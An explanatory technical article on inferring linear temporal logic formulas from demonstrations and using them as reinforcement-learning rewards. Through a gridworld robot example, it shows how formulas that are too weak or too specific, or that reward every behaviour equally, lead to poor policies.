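# What happens when a learned temporal formula that is too weak or too specific is used as a reward

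## How a formula inferred from demonstrations becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to write the reward function, which is hard to do well for a task with several stages. An alternative is to record a teacher performing the task a few times and infer a formula from these recordings, called demonstrations. The formula is written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how events follow one another. The agent then earns reward when its own behaviour satisfies the formula.

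In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues inferred formulas from demonstrations of tasks such as setting a dinner table. They assumed that every demonstration was acceptable, and they searched among formulas that join three kinds of conditions, or clauses, with "and": things that must hold throughout, subtasks that the agent must complete at some point, and orderings between subtasks. They suggested that the inferred formula could be used as a reward signal, among other things.

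The inferred formula is too weak if it accepts behaviour the teacher would reject, and too specific if it rejects behaviour the teacher would accept. Both errors are easiest to see in a world small enough to check by hand.

### The gridworld

A robot moves north, south, east or west over a grid of tiles. Most tiles are blank. Some are lava, some are water, one is a drying tile, and two are chargers, one in the north-west and one in the south-east. The robot should reach either charger and never touch lava. If it steps in water, it must visit the drying tile before it charges. The example adapts a world from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017).

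Their paper also gives a reason for preferring a formula to an ordinary numerical reward. They removed the water and the drying tile from the grid and used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique, to learn a numerical reward from the demonstrations. An agent maximizing that reward avoided the lava and recharged. Then they removed the top-left charger and changed nothing else, and the path with the highest reward now ran through lava. A numerical reward lets an agent trade one thing against another, and the terms of the trade can shift when the map changes. A condition such as "never touch lava" doesn't allow that trade.

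### Traces and operators

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the current state. The gridworld needs four: *charge*, *lava*, *water* and *dry*, each true when the robot stands on a tile of that kind. A fifth, *nw*, is true only on the north-west charger, where *charge* is also true. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there, and a trace is the sequence of these sets over one run. A robot that crosses a blank tile, steps in water, dries off and charges in the south-east produces the trace ∅, {water}, {dry}, {charge}. Two routes over different blank tiles produce the same trace if their timing matches.

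Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, states conditions on such sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), set out its semantics. Besides ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), it has operators for time:

- F charge, "eventually": the robot stands on a charger at some step.
- G ¬lava, "always": the robot is off the lava at every step.
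- X dry, "next": the robot is on the drying tile one step later. This is false at the last step of a trace, because no later step exists.
- ¬charge U dry, "until": the robot reaches the drying tile at some step and does not charge before then.
- ¬charge W dry, "until, or forever": the same, except that the robot may also never reach the drying tile, provided it never charges.

Some temporal formulas mean something different on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F charge requires the robot to return to a charger infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, a formula of this form constrains only the last step, so the robot need only end on a charger. A formula that reads naturally can therefore accept traces its author did not intend.

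The task in the gridworld has this target formula, meaning the formula that accepts exactly what the teacher would accept:

T = F charge ∧ G ¬lava ∧ G(water → (¬charge W dry))

Because T uses W rather than U, a robot that charges properly and then walks through a puddle may end the episode wet, as long as it does not charge again. With U, it would fail unless it reached the drying tile before the episode ended. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote the same task with past-time operators ("historically", "once", "since"). T is a future-time version, and the two versions accept the same runs because no tile is both a charger and a drying tile.

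A formula's language is the set of all traces that satisfy it. Adding a clause with "and" can shrink the language but never enlarge it, while adding an alternative with "or" does the reverse. Most of the discussion of weakness and specificity below relies on comparing languages.

Robot arms and drones produce real-valued signals, which yes-or-no propositions describe poorly. Signal temporal logic (STL) instead uses threshold conditions, such as "the distance to the charger is at most 0.5 metres", and puts time windows on its operators, so that "eventually" can mean "within ten seconds". It also measures the degree of satisfaction with a score called robustness. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) scores a single threshold condition by its signed distance from the threshold, takes the minimum of the parts for "and" and the maximum for "or", and flips the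 sign for "not". "Eventually" takes the maximum over its time window, and "always" takes the minimum. If a robot's closest approach to the charger within the ten seconds is 0.2 metres, it scores 0.3; if it gets no nearer than 0.9 metres, it scores −0.4. A positive score implies satisfaction. Because the minima and maxima run over the whole history of the signal, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses robustness for evaluation and not directly as the reward. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles a signal that is still unfinished by using an interval that contains the final score however the episode continues.

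### From formula to reward

LTLf has the same difficulty with history. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms make the Markov assumption that the reward depends only on the present state and action, and T violates it. From the same tile beside the charger, the next step completes the task for a dry robot but ruins the episode for a wet one. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) lists other such everyday tasks, such as bringing coffee only after a request or entering a restricted area only after getting permission. The remedy is to add just enough memory of the past to the state.

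One way to keep that memory is progression. After every step, a program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the rules. Let σ be the set of propositions true at the current step, and write prog(σ, φ) for the rewritten form of φ:

- A proposition becomes *true* if it is in σ, and *false* otherwise.
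- For ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ, the program rewrites the parts and puts the connective back.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ). Either ψ comes true now, or φ holds now and the whole condition carries over to the next step.

The rules for the other operators follow from these. F φ remains until φ holds, then becomes true. G φ remains as long as φ holds and becomes false when φ fails. W is updated the same way as U. The two differ only at the end of the episode, when a remaining F or U counts as a failure and a remaining G or W counts as a success.

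When a robot working under T crosses blank tiles, the formula doesn't change. When it steps in water, the drying rule adds a new obligation, ¬charge W dry, to the formula. On the drying tile, this obligation becomes true and disappears, which leaves T as it was at the start. On the charger, F charge becomes true and disappears, leaving the two "always" clauses. If the robot had gone straight from the water to the charger, ¬charge W dry would have become false, making the whole formula false, and no later step could make it true again.

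However long the robot wanders, only five remainders can occur:

| State | Situation | What remains to satisfy | If the episode ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | not charged, dry | T | reject |
| q1 | not charged, wet | T ∧ (¬charge W dry) | reject |
| q2 | charged, dry | G ¬lava ∧ the drying rule | accept |
| q3 | charged, wet | G ¬lava ∧ the drying rule ∧ (¬charge W dry) | accept |
| q4 | touched lava or charged while wet | false | reject |

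These states and the moves between them form a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace one step at a time and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent one. T needs only five states, but in the worst case the translation is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that computes controllers directly from formulas, without reinforcement learning. It uses progression to build the automaton state by state, so it may find an answer before the automaton is complete.

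A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a rule that picks the next state from the propositions now true, and a rule that picks the reward. In the paper's example, an office robot gets no reward in the starting state. Fetching coffee moves the machine to another state, from which delivering the coffee to the office gives a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration on the way ends the episode with no reward. Reward machines can give rewards of different sizes at many points. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola et al., 2026) notes that the automaton of an LTLf formula is a simple special case with a binary reward.

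The remaining step is to join the two kinds of state. If s is the state of the environment (which tile the robot is on) and q the state of the automaton, the agent learns over pairs (s, q). An action a moves the robot to s′ with the environment's usual probability, and the automaton follows along:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function and δ the automaton's transition rule. This joined process is the product of environment and automaton. Over the pairs, the reward is Markovian again. The tile beside the charger now appears twice, once with q0 and once with q1, and the agent can learn to step onto the charger in one case and turn away in the other. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, state the equivalence on which this rests: every policy for the product has a counterpart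 in the original history-dependent problem that earns the same reward, and the converse holds too. Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning therefore apply without change.

Methods differ in when they give the reward. Vaezipoor and colleagues give +1 when the formula has progressed to true and −1 when it has progressed to false, and end the episode there. That works for "reach red, then green" but not for T, because G ¬lava cannot become true while steps remain. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of plain progression over infinite traces. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) counts a task as done once only "always"-type conditions remain, which under T happens when a dry robot first charges. De Giacomo and colleagues allow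 a special proposition, Done, that is true only when the episode is over, so that a formula can delay the reward until then.

The gridworld uses the last of these. Every episode lasts the same number of steps, and at the end the agent gets 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a policy's expected reward is then the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. The agent has no reason to prefer an accepted trace that is short, cautious, or similar to what the teacher did over any other accepted trace. A reward this infrequent is hard to learn from, so designers often add intermediate rewards to guide the search, but success is still defined by the formula.

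### Five formulas that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the teacher gives five demonstrations that all satisfy T. Some cross water and visit the drying tile, others stay dry, and all five happen to end at the north-west charger. As is usual, the learner gets no examples of failure. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*: collecting failures from a self-driving car would require letting it hit pedestrians.

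A demonstration rules out only the formulas that reject it, so every formula that accepts all five traces remains a candidate, however large its language (the set of traces it accepts). Roy and colleagues describe how a learner can end up at either extreme. A search for the most concise formula that fits returns *true*, which every trace satisfies, while a search for the smallest language returns only a list of the given traces. More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity, since *true* fits any number of them and the list can always grow. Roy and colleagues trace this result to Gold, who showed in 1967 that exact identification from positive examples alone is impossible for classes of models that include LTLf formulas. An inference method therefore needs a further preference, for instance for short formulas or for formulas that random behaviour seldom satisfies.

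Five candidates mark out the range between the extremes:

- A = true. It accepts every trace.
- B = G(water → (¬charge W dry)), the drying rule alone. It accepts every trace in which the robot never charges while wet. That includes traces that go through lava and traces that never reach a charger. A robot that keeps away from water satisfies B vacuously, meaning that the "if" part never comes into play.
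- C = F charge ∧ G ¬lava. It accepts every trace that reaches a charger and avoids lava, whether the robot charges wet or dry.
- D = T ∧ F nw. It accepts the traces that satisfy T and visit the north-west charger at some step.
- E = e₁ ∨ e₂ ∨ e₃ ∨ e₄ ∨ e₅, where each eᵢ spells out one demonstrated trace. LTLf can do this with nested X operators that fix which propositions hold at each step, closed off by ¬X true, which holds only at the last step. E accepts those five traces and no others.

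Six possible runs separate the candidates from T and from one another:

| Run | T | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five demonstrations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dry route to the north-west charger, one step slower than any demonstration | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Through water, over the drying tile, to the south-east charger only | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
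| Through water and straight to the north-west charger | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Across lava to a charger, without touching water | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Back and forth over blank tiles until the episode ends | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A, B and C are too weak, since each accepts at least one run that T rejects. D and E are too specific. These classifications assume that the runs are feasible, meaning that some sequence of moves on the grid produces them. If a wall cut off the south-east charger, D and T would accept the same feasible runs, and D's extra clause would do no harm until the wall was removed.

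D accepts everything E accepts, and T accepts everything D accepts. T is B ∧ C, so B and C each accept everything T accepts, but neither accepts everything the other does. In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot had a version of C built in, and B had to be learned from the demonstrations. A formula can also be too weak and too specific at once. For example, C ∧ F nw fits all five demonstrations, but it lets the robot charge while wet and rules out the south-east charger.

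## What makes a learned formula too weak or too specific

In the gridworld, six runs were enough to distinguish the five candidates. A learned formula seldom comes with runs that distinguish it from the alternatives so well, which is why the definitions have to cover every possible trace.

### Comparing languages on feasible traces

For a fixed environment and episode length, a trace is feasible if some sequence of actions produces it with positive probability. L(φ) is the language of a formula φ, and T is the target formula, as before.

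- φ is too weak if some feasible trace belongs to L(φ) but not to L(T).
- φ is too specific if some feasible trace belongs to L(T) but not to L(φ).

A formula that is neither too weak nor too specific agrees with T on every trace that can occur in the environment, so it works equally well as a reward even if it is written differently. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call two such formulas equivalent relative to the environment. One of their examples comes from Taxi, a standard benchmark in which a cab picks up a passenger and delivers them. The cab cannot deliver a passenger it never picked up, so "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and then eventually deliver" accept the same feasible traces, and a learner can drop the pickup clause without making the reward worse.

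A formula can also be trivial when only feasible traces are considered. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that receives one execution of a two-process algorithm and may return a formula that only requires process 0 to begin at its first instruction. Many conceivable traces violate that formula, but no execution of the algorithm does, so on feasible traces it is equivalent to *true*, the candidate A. More executions would not necessarily change the result, since they all start the same way. In a simulated office, Roy and Huang found that a formula requiring the robot to start in a labelled cell was equivalent to *false*, because no feasible run starts in one.

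Whether C has an error therefore depends on the map, as it did for D and the walled-off charger. C has no error on a grid without water, but a single puddle on the way to a charger makes it too weak.

Each error has its own test, so a formula can fail both, as C ∧ F nw does. Adding the drying rule gives D, which is still too specific, and dropping F nw gives C, which is still too weak. Reaching T takes both changes, so making the formula only stricter or only looser isn't enough. Demonstrations can easily lead to both errors, since they may leave one requirement untested while sharing some accidental habit.

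### Length, labels and vacuous satisfaction

A formula's length doesn't show whether it is too weak or too specific. T ∨ F lava is longer than T and accepts more. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for short formulas that fit a demonstrator's behaviour better than they fit random behaviour. In one test world, the demonstrator wanted to be in a "good" state at every step, but even the right action reached that state with a probability of only 0.01. Over three runs of ten steps, the demonstrator got there once. The correct formula, G good, and the contradictory formula G *false*, which no trace satisfies, each have two symbols, and they received the same score when the method used only the states visited. G *false* was among the best trade-offs between length and fit in 18 of 20 searches, and G good in the other two.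 When the method used the demonstrator's actions instead, G good was among the best in all 20. G *true*, which every trace satisfies, also has two symbols, so formulas of the same length can accept everything, nothing, or the right behaviour.

Wrong labels can make a formula look too weak. Suppose the robot's camera mistakes a lava tile for a blank one. T then accepts a run across that tile, which the teacher would reject. Comparing formulas cannot reveal this labelling error, because every formula is evaluated on the same faulty trace. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) treats accurate labelling as a separate difficulty from writing the formula. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the labels are known and correct. A missing proposition is a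 worse problem. Without *water*, a run through a puddle to the charger can have the same trace as a run over blank tiles, in which case no formula can accept one and reject the other. The definitions above assume that the propositions are rich enough for a target formula to exist.

Vacuous satisfaction can be acceptable, since a robot under T may properly stay dry. It is a problem in inference because a rule whose "if" part never comes true in any demonstration fits them all without any support from them. One of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' candidate rules required the robot to be wet before it enters lava. Every demonstration that avoids lava satisfies this rule. Adding it to C, which already forbids lava, changes nothing, so a learner that chose it would still have a formula that is too weak.

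### What each error does to an optimal policy

P(π, φ) is the probability that a run of policy π satisfies φ. A policy is optimal for φ if no other policy has a higher P(π, φ). Ambadkar and colleagues define the learning problem this way, and the definition matches the gridworld's reward. A formula φ implies ψ if every feasible trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ.

If φ implies ψ and some policy satisfies φ with probability 1, then every policy that is optimal for φ is also optimal for ψ.

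*Proof.* Let π be optimal for φ. Some policy satisfies φ with probability 1, so P(π, φ) = 1. Every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so P(π, ψ) ≥ P(π, φ) = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so π is optimal for ψ.

The converse is false. T implies C, but a robot that walks through water straight onto the charger satisfies C with probability 1, and is therefore optimal for C, while satisfying T with probability 0.

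The condition about probability 1 matters too. Suppose the only route to the north-west charger crosses a slippery tile, from which the robot slides into lava with probability 0.4, while the route to the south-east charger is safe. A policy that is optimal for D must take the slippery route, so it satisfies both D and T with probability 0.6. Going south-east would satisfy T with probability 1. Optimizing for D therefore makes the robot less likely to satisfy T, even though D always implies T.

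Part of the guarantee still holds when the policy is not optimal. The inequality in the proof applies to any policy, so a robot that satisfies D in 97% of its runs satisfies T in at least 97% of them. This is useful in practice because training rarely ends at an exact optimum.

If a formula is too weak but not too specific, such as C, take T as φ and C as ψ. As long as T is fully achievable, every policy that does the task properly is still optimal for C. But bad policies are optimal too, so whether the robot dries off before charging depends on tie-breaking: the learning algorithm's random starting values, the order in which it explores, or a preference for short episodes that the designer added for other reasons.

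For a formula that is too specific but not too weak, take D as φ and T as ψ. On the ordinary grid, D is fully achievable, so every optimal policy does the task, though the robot always charges in the north-west, which is unnecessary but acceptable. This protection lasts only while D is fully achievable. If someone removes the north-west charger, no policy satisfies D, so every policy is optimal for it, including those that cross lava. C ∧ F nw neither implies T nor follows from it, so it has neither form of protection.

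Ambadkar and colleagues make formulas more specific on purpose. Their system, AutoSpec, starts from a specification that is correct but gives an agent too little guidance to learn from. (They call it "under-specified", which here does not mean too weak.) AutoSpec then narrows the specification so that any run satisfying the new version also satisfies the old one. In a nine-room maze, for example, the agent had to pass through a region containing an inescapable trap on its way to the goal, and AutoSpec excluded the trap from that region. It accepts a change to one stage of a task only if a policy trained on the changed stage succeeds with a probability above a threshold set by the user. This test is a practical form of the inclusion result's condition that narrowing is harmless if the narrower task can still be done.

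### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

A learner's preference among the formulas that fit the demonstrations decides which error it is likely to make. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the teacher with an agent that acts at random. For a candidate φ, let r be its random satisfaction rate and s the probability that the teacher satisfies it, which they estimate by the fraction of demonstrations that do. They then need the probability that a teacher pursuing φ would produce a given run. Many distributions over runs agree with s, and they take the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little else as possible about the teacher. Compared with random behaviour, it multiplies the probability of every satisfying run by s/r and that of every violating run by (1 − s)/(1 − r). Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives the score

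score(φ) = s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

This is the information gain, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability r. With N demonstrations, the probability of φ is roughly proportional to exp(N × score). A formula and its negation would get the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also rule out any formula that the teacher satisfies less often than the random agent.

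If every demonstration satisfies φ, then s = 1, the second term disappears, and the score is −ln r. A rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time earns little credit from a demonstration that satisfies it, while a rule that random behaviour almost never satisfies earns a lot. The following rates are assumptions for the gridworld:

| Formula | Assumed random satisfaction rate | Score per demonstration |
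|---|---|---|
| A (*true*) | 1 | 0 |
| C (charge, avoid lava) | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| T (target) | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| E (list of the five demonstrations) | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

After five demonstrations, T is 4⁵ = 1,024 times as probable as C, so the criterion strongly favors T over the weaker formula. But it favors E even more, making it about 3 × 10²³ times as probable as T. Other random satisfaction rates would change these numbers but not the ranking, because E implies T, T implies C and C implies A, and a formula can't have a lower random satisfaction rate than one that implies it. D falls between T and E for the same reason. Whenever two candidates accept the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the more specific one scores at least as high, so E can be excluded only by restricting the list of candidates.

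Their experiment had such a list. Each candidate added one rule to the robot's existing version of C, and a small grammar built that rule from the four tile colours. The grammar had no proposition for a particular charger and could not spell out a trace step by step, so neither D nor E could appear. After removing trivially false rules, they had 930 candidates.

Computing a random satisfaction rate exactly is hard in general, so the algorithm avoids it when it can. It orders the candidates by implication and works from the most specific towards the weakest. It skips any candidate that accepts no more demonstrations than one directly before it in this order, because such a candidate cannot score higher. With five demonstrations, the search computed 172 rates instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds. It returned exactly the missing rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet.

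The experiment used one small world, and the list contained the right answer. It shows that the criterion can pick the correct rule from a sensible list. This is less useful to a designer who must write the list without knowing the rule and may include a proposition like *nw* because it seems harmless.

The score also tolerates imperfect demonstrations. If the teacher carelessly charges while wet in one of the five runs, T accepts only four runs and its score drops to 1.9, still above C's 1.6. But this tolerance can also favour a formula that is too specific. If all five runs are good, a candidate that rejects one of them but has a random satisfaction rate of 0.01 scores 3.2, ahead of T at 3.0.

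### Small languages, short formulas and many clauses

Random satisfaction rates require a model of the environment, but Roy and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the formulas' languages directly. Their learner looks for a formula that accepts all the demonstrations, has at most n distinct subformulas, and has a minimal language, meaning that no other formula meeting the first two conditions has a strictly smaller one. It starts from *true* and repeatedly searches for a formula with a smaller language until none is left. The bound n limits which formulas the learner can choose, as the restricted grammar did for Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. If n is too low, no allowed formula can express the task, and if it is high enough, the learner can choose a formula that accepts only the demonstrations.

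Even a well-chosen bound may not lead to the target. Replacing the W in T's drying rule with U gives a formula of the same length, but one that requires a robot that steps in water to reach the drying tile before the episode ends. All five demonstrations satisfy this formula, because every robot that got wet later dried off. Its language is strictly smaller than T's, since it rejects the trace of a robot that charges properly and later ends the episode standing in a puddle. So at any bound that admits T as written, T is not minimal, and the learner cannot return it. The learner also cannot return a formula that accepts everything T accepts and more, because T would then have the smaller language, so any formula it returns must reject some trace that T accepts.

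A formula with a small language can still be too weak. Roy and colleagues treat the system as a black box, so their learner compares languages over all conceivable traces. A clause such as G ¬(lava ∧ water) makes the language smaller but excludes no runs on a grid where no tile is both lava and water. A formula can have a small language because of such clauses and still accept feasible runs that the teacher would reject.

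They generated 10,000 satisfying traces of length 10 from each of 12 common formula patterns, then ran two versions of the learner with a size bound of 10. The learned formula implied the true one in five cases with the faster version and in three with the other. In every remaining case, the learned formula accepted some trace that the true formula rejects, even though the method is designed to keep languages small. The result is better evidence about these implementations than about language minimality itself, because the faster version used a shortcut that gives up the guarantee of minimality, every search had a time limit, and at least two of the patterns, as written, have more than ten distinct subformulas.

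*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) presents a learner that finds the smallest formula separating acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. It uses a logic solver to search for a separating formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on until it finds one. The paper requires the smallest formula because it is always possible to build a separating formula that merely records the examples, by describing the first step at which each acceptable trace differs from each unacceptable one and combining the descriptions.

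This approach depends heavily on unacceptable traces. The definition doesn't require any, and without them the learner again returns *true* or a formula about as uninformative. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) compares methods for learning temporal formulas, and only two of the twelve entries in its comparison work from acceptable traces alone.

A few unacceptable traces may not be enough, either. Suppose the gridworld learner also gets one bad run, which starts on a blank tile like the demonstrations, crosses lava and ends at the south-east charger. The teacher means to show that lava is forbidden. But all five demonstrations visit the north-west charger and the bad run doesn't, so F nw separates them with only two subformulas, while G ¬lava needs three. The shortest formula is therefore too weak, because it permits lava, and too specific, because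 it rejects runs that visit only the south-east charger. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. From one good trace (A, then B from then on) and one bad trace (B, then R from then on), a learner may conclude that the robot must start in A and then stay in B, when the developer only wanted it not to get stuck in R.

Shah and colleagues measure specificity by counting clauses. Their method combines a prior probability for each formula with a likelihood based on the size principle from psychology, under which an example counts for more if the hypothesis permits fewer things. A formula with k clauses gives each demonstration that satisfies it a likelihood proportional to 2ᵏ, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that still satisfies the formula. In the gridworld, C has two clauses, T has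 three and D has four. Before the prior is applied, five demonstrations favour T over C by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and D over T by another 32. Counting clauses is a rough measure of strictness. Adding the clause G ¬(lava ∧ water), which rules nothing out, would also increase the likelihood by a factor of 32 here, but it would leave the random satisfaction rate, and hence the information gain, unchanged.

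They also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses and gives a nearly maximal value to any formula a demonstration satisfies. In a simulated task in which an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats, this version was worse at recovering the whole specification. It favoured simple formulas that had a high prior probability but captured little of the task. Leaving out the size principle therefore makes weak formulas more likely, although using it makes superfluous clauses more likely.

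Applying the size principle to 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table produced a formula with a superfluous clause. The true specification required the large plate to come before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that favoured long chains of ordered steps, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon, although four of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule.

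Shah and colleagues note that such extra orderings over-constrain a task without causing incorrect behaviour. By the inclusion result, this is true as long as the robot can still follow the orderings. If a guest has placed the spoon but not the fork before the robot arrives, the robot cannot satisfy the fork-before-spoon rule, even though it could still set the table correctly.

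## When every behaviour earns the same reward

A robot at that half-set table earns 0 whatever it does next, because nothing it does can satisfy the formula. A gridworld robot working under A, the formula *true*, earns 1 whatever it does, because every behaviour satisfies *true*. Reinforcement learning improves behaviour by comparing episodes that earned more with episodes that earned less, so neither robot can learn when all its episodes earn the same reward.

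### How the signal disappears

Let p be the probability that an episode under the current policy satisfies the formula. The reward R is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The variance is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in small steps. For each episode they compute g, the gradient of the log-probability of that episode, which is the direction that would make the episode more likely. They multiply g by R − b, where the baseline b is usually the average reward, and average the results over a batch. Let g₁ be the average of g over satisfying episodes and g₀ the average over violating ones. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so g averages to zero: p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀ = 0. The baseline therefore drops out of the expected update, leaving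 p g₁. The same equation gives g₁ = (1 − p)(g₁ − g₀), so

expected update = p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀).

The update points from what failed episodes have in common towards what successful ones have in common, and its size scales with the reward's variance. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) derives a related result, that the expected update is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation if g is bounded.

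In practice the learner sees only a batch. If the baseline is the batch average and all episodes earn the same, every R − b is zero and the policy doesn't move. A batch of n episodes contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the map has one remote puddle, and a random robot satisfies B, the drying rule, with p = 0.999. Then 0.999³² ≈ 0.968, so only about 3% of batches of 32 contain a failure to learn from. By symmetry, at p = 0.001 only about 3% contain a success. The random satisfaction rates assumed earlier for the gridworld give these figures for an untrained robot:

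| Formula | p | Reward variance | Batches of 32 with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (*true*) | 1 | 0 | none |
| C (charge, avoid lava) | 0.2 | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| T (target) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 81% |
| E (list of the five demonstrations) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.003% |
| D after someone removes the north-west charger | 0 | 0 | none |

E is satisfiable, but the learner would wait about 31,000 batches for its first success. Waiting would not help with A, or with D without its charger. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which trains language models to solve problems by writing code, likewise notes that extra training steps cannot recover a signal from tasks whose reward never varies.

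Many algorithms also divide R − b by the batch's standard deviation. This doesn't help when all the rewards in a batch are equal, and it makes the update erratic in the rare batch where they differ. With one failure among 32 episodes, the failure gets a weight of −5.6 and each success a weight of 0.18, so a single episode largely decides the update. *SEVA* (2026) reports this collapse in a language model trained with a 0/1 reward. The standard deviation of rewards within groups of answers fell from roughly 0.5 to about 0.05 after 350 updates, and by then the gradient was effectively zero.

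Q-learning also gets no guidance from these rewards. It estimates the reward that will follow each action in each state. Every correct estimate is 1 under A and 0 under an impossible formula, so no action is better than another. If the estimates start at 0, they never change under an impossible formula. Under A, the estimate for the first action the robot tries rises towards 1 while those for untried actions stay at 0. The robot then repeats that action, which an observer could easily mistake for learned behaviour, until exploration evens out the estimates.

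### A perfect score and a score of zero

The two cases look very different on a training curve. Under A, the satisfaction rate is 100% from the first episode, before any update. Only the early episodes reveal the problem, because a well-trained agent with a good formula also ends at 100%. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) removes one source of such formulas before training. It adapts a language that combines STL formulas into trees, and replaces the operator for "up to n repetitions" because such conditions are trivial to satisfy.

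A score stuck at zero is more alarming but harder to interpret, because an impossible formula and a difficult one produce the same curve. A formula may also be impossible only from starting positions that no demonstration covered. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, an agent had to fetch a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, five runs of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, averaged a reward of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.44. One successful run and four runs at zero would give these figures. Five runs with a reward machine that treated fetching the key as a separate stage averaged 0.98, so the door was reachable.

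When success is possible but rare, training can begin with easier tasks. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) is a benchmark suite for agents that follow temporal logic instructions. It defines the objective as 0/1 satisfaction of the formula and offers curricula that raise the difficulty in stages. *R1-Code-Interpreter* orders its problems by 4p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and starts with the highest. This quantity is the reward variance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its largest model averaged 72.4% on held-out tasks with this ordering and 63.6% without a curriculum. Neither approach can help with a formula that every policy always satisfies or that no policy ever satisfies.

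### What decides the behaviour instead

With a constant reward, the policy stays near its starting point or drifts with training noise. Designers often first train a robot to imitate the demonstrations. Such a robot may keep charging properly under A, and the designer may credit the formula for behaviour that came entirely from imitation.

When the task reward is the same for every behaviour, any other terms in the reward determine what the policy learns. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for random behaviour, so under a constant task reward the best policy is to pick actions uniformly at random. Language-model training often adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. According to *R1-Code-Interpreter*, when the task reward stops varying, this penalty determines the update and pulls the model back to the reference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*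 (2025) extends the variance bound to rewards that include such a penalty, so the bound depends on the variance of the total reward.

For robots, the usual extra term is a penalty for using energy. Suppose the gridworld robot can also wait, waiting has no penalty, and each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward. Under T, a robot that is 12 moves from a charger earns 0.88 by going there and 0 by staying put, so the penalty does little harm. Under A, or under B from a dry tile, standing still earns the full 1 and every move reduces it. Standing still is also optimal under D once the north-west charger is gone, since it earns 0 and everything else earns less. A robot can therefore stand still because its formula is far too weak or because its formula is impossible to satisfy.

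The movement penalty can make even a good formula a poor reward early in training. A robot that acts randomly and makes 32 moves in a 40-step episode loses 0.32 to the penalty, while it earns 0.05 on average under T. The first updates therefore favour moving less, so the robot reaches a charger even less often.

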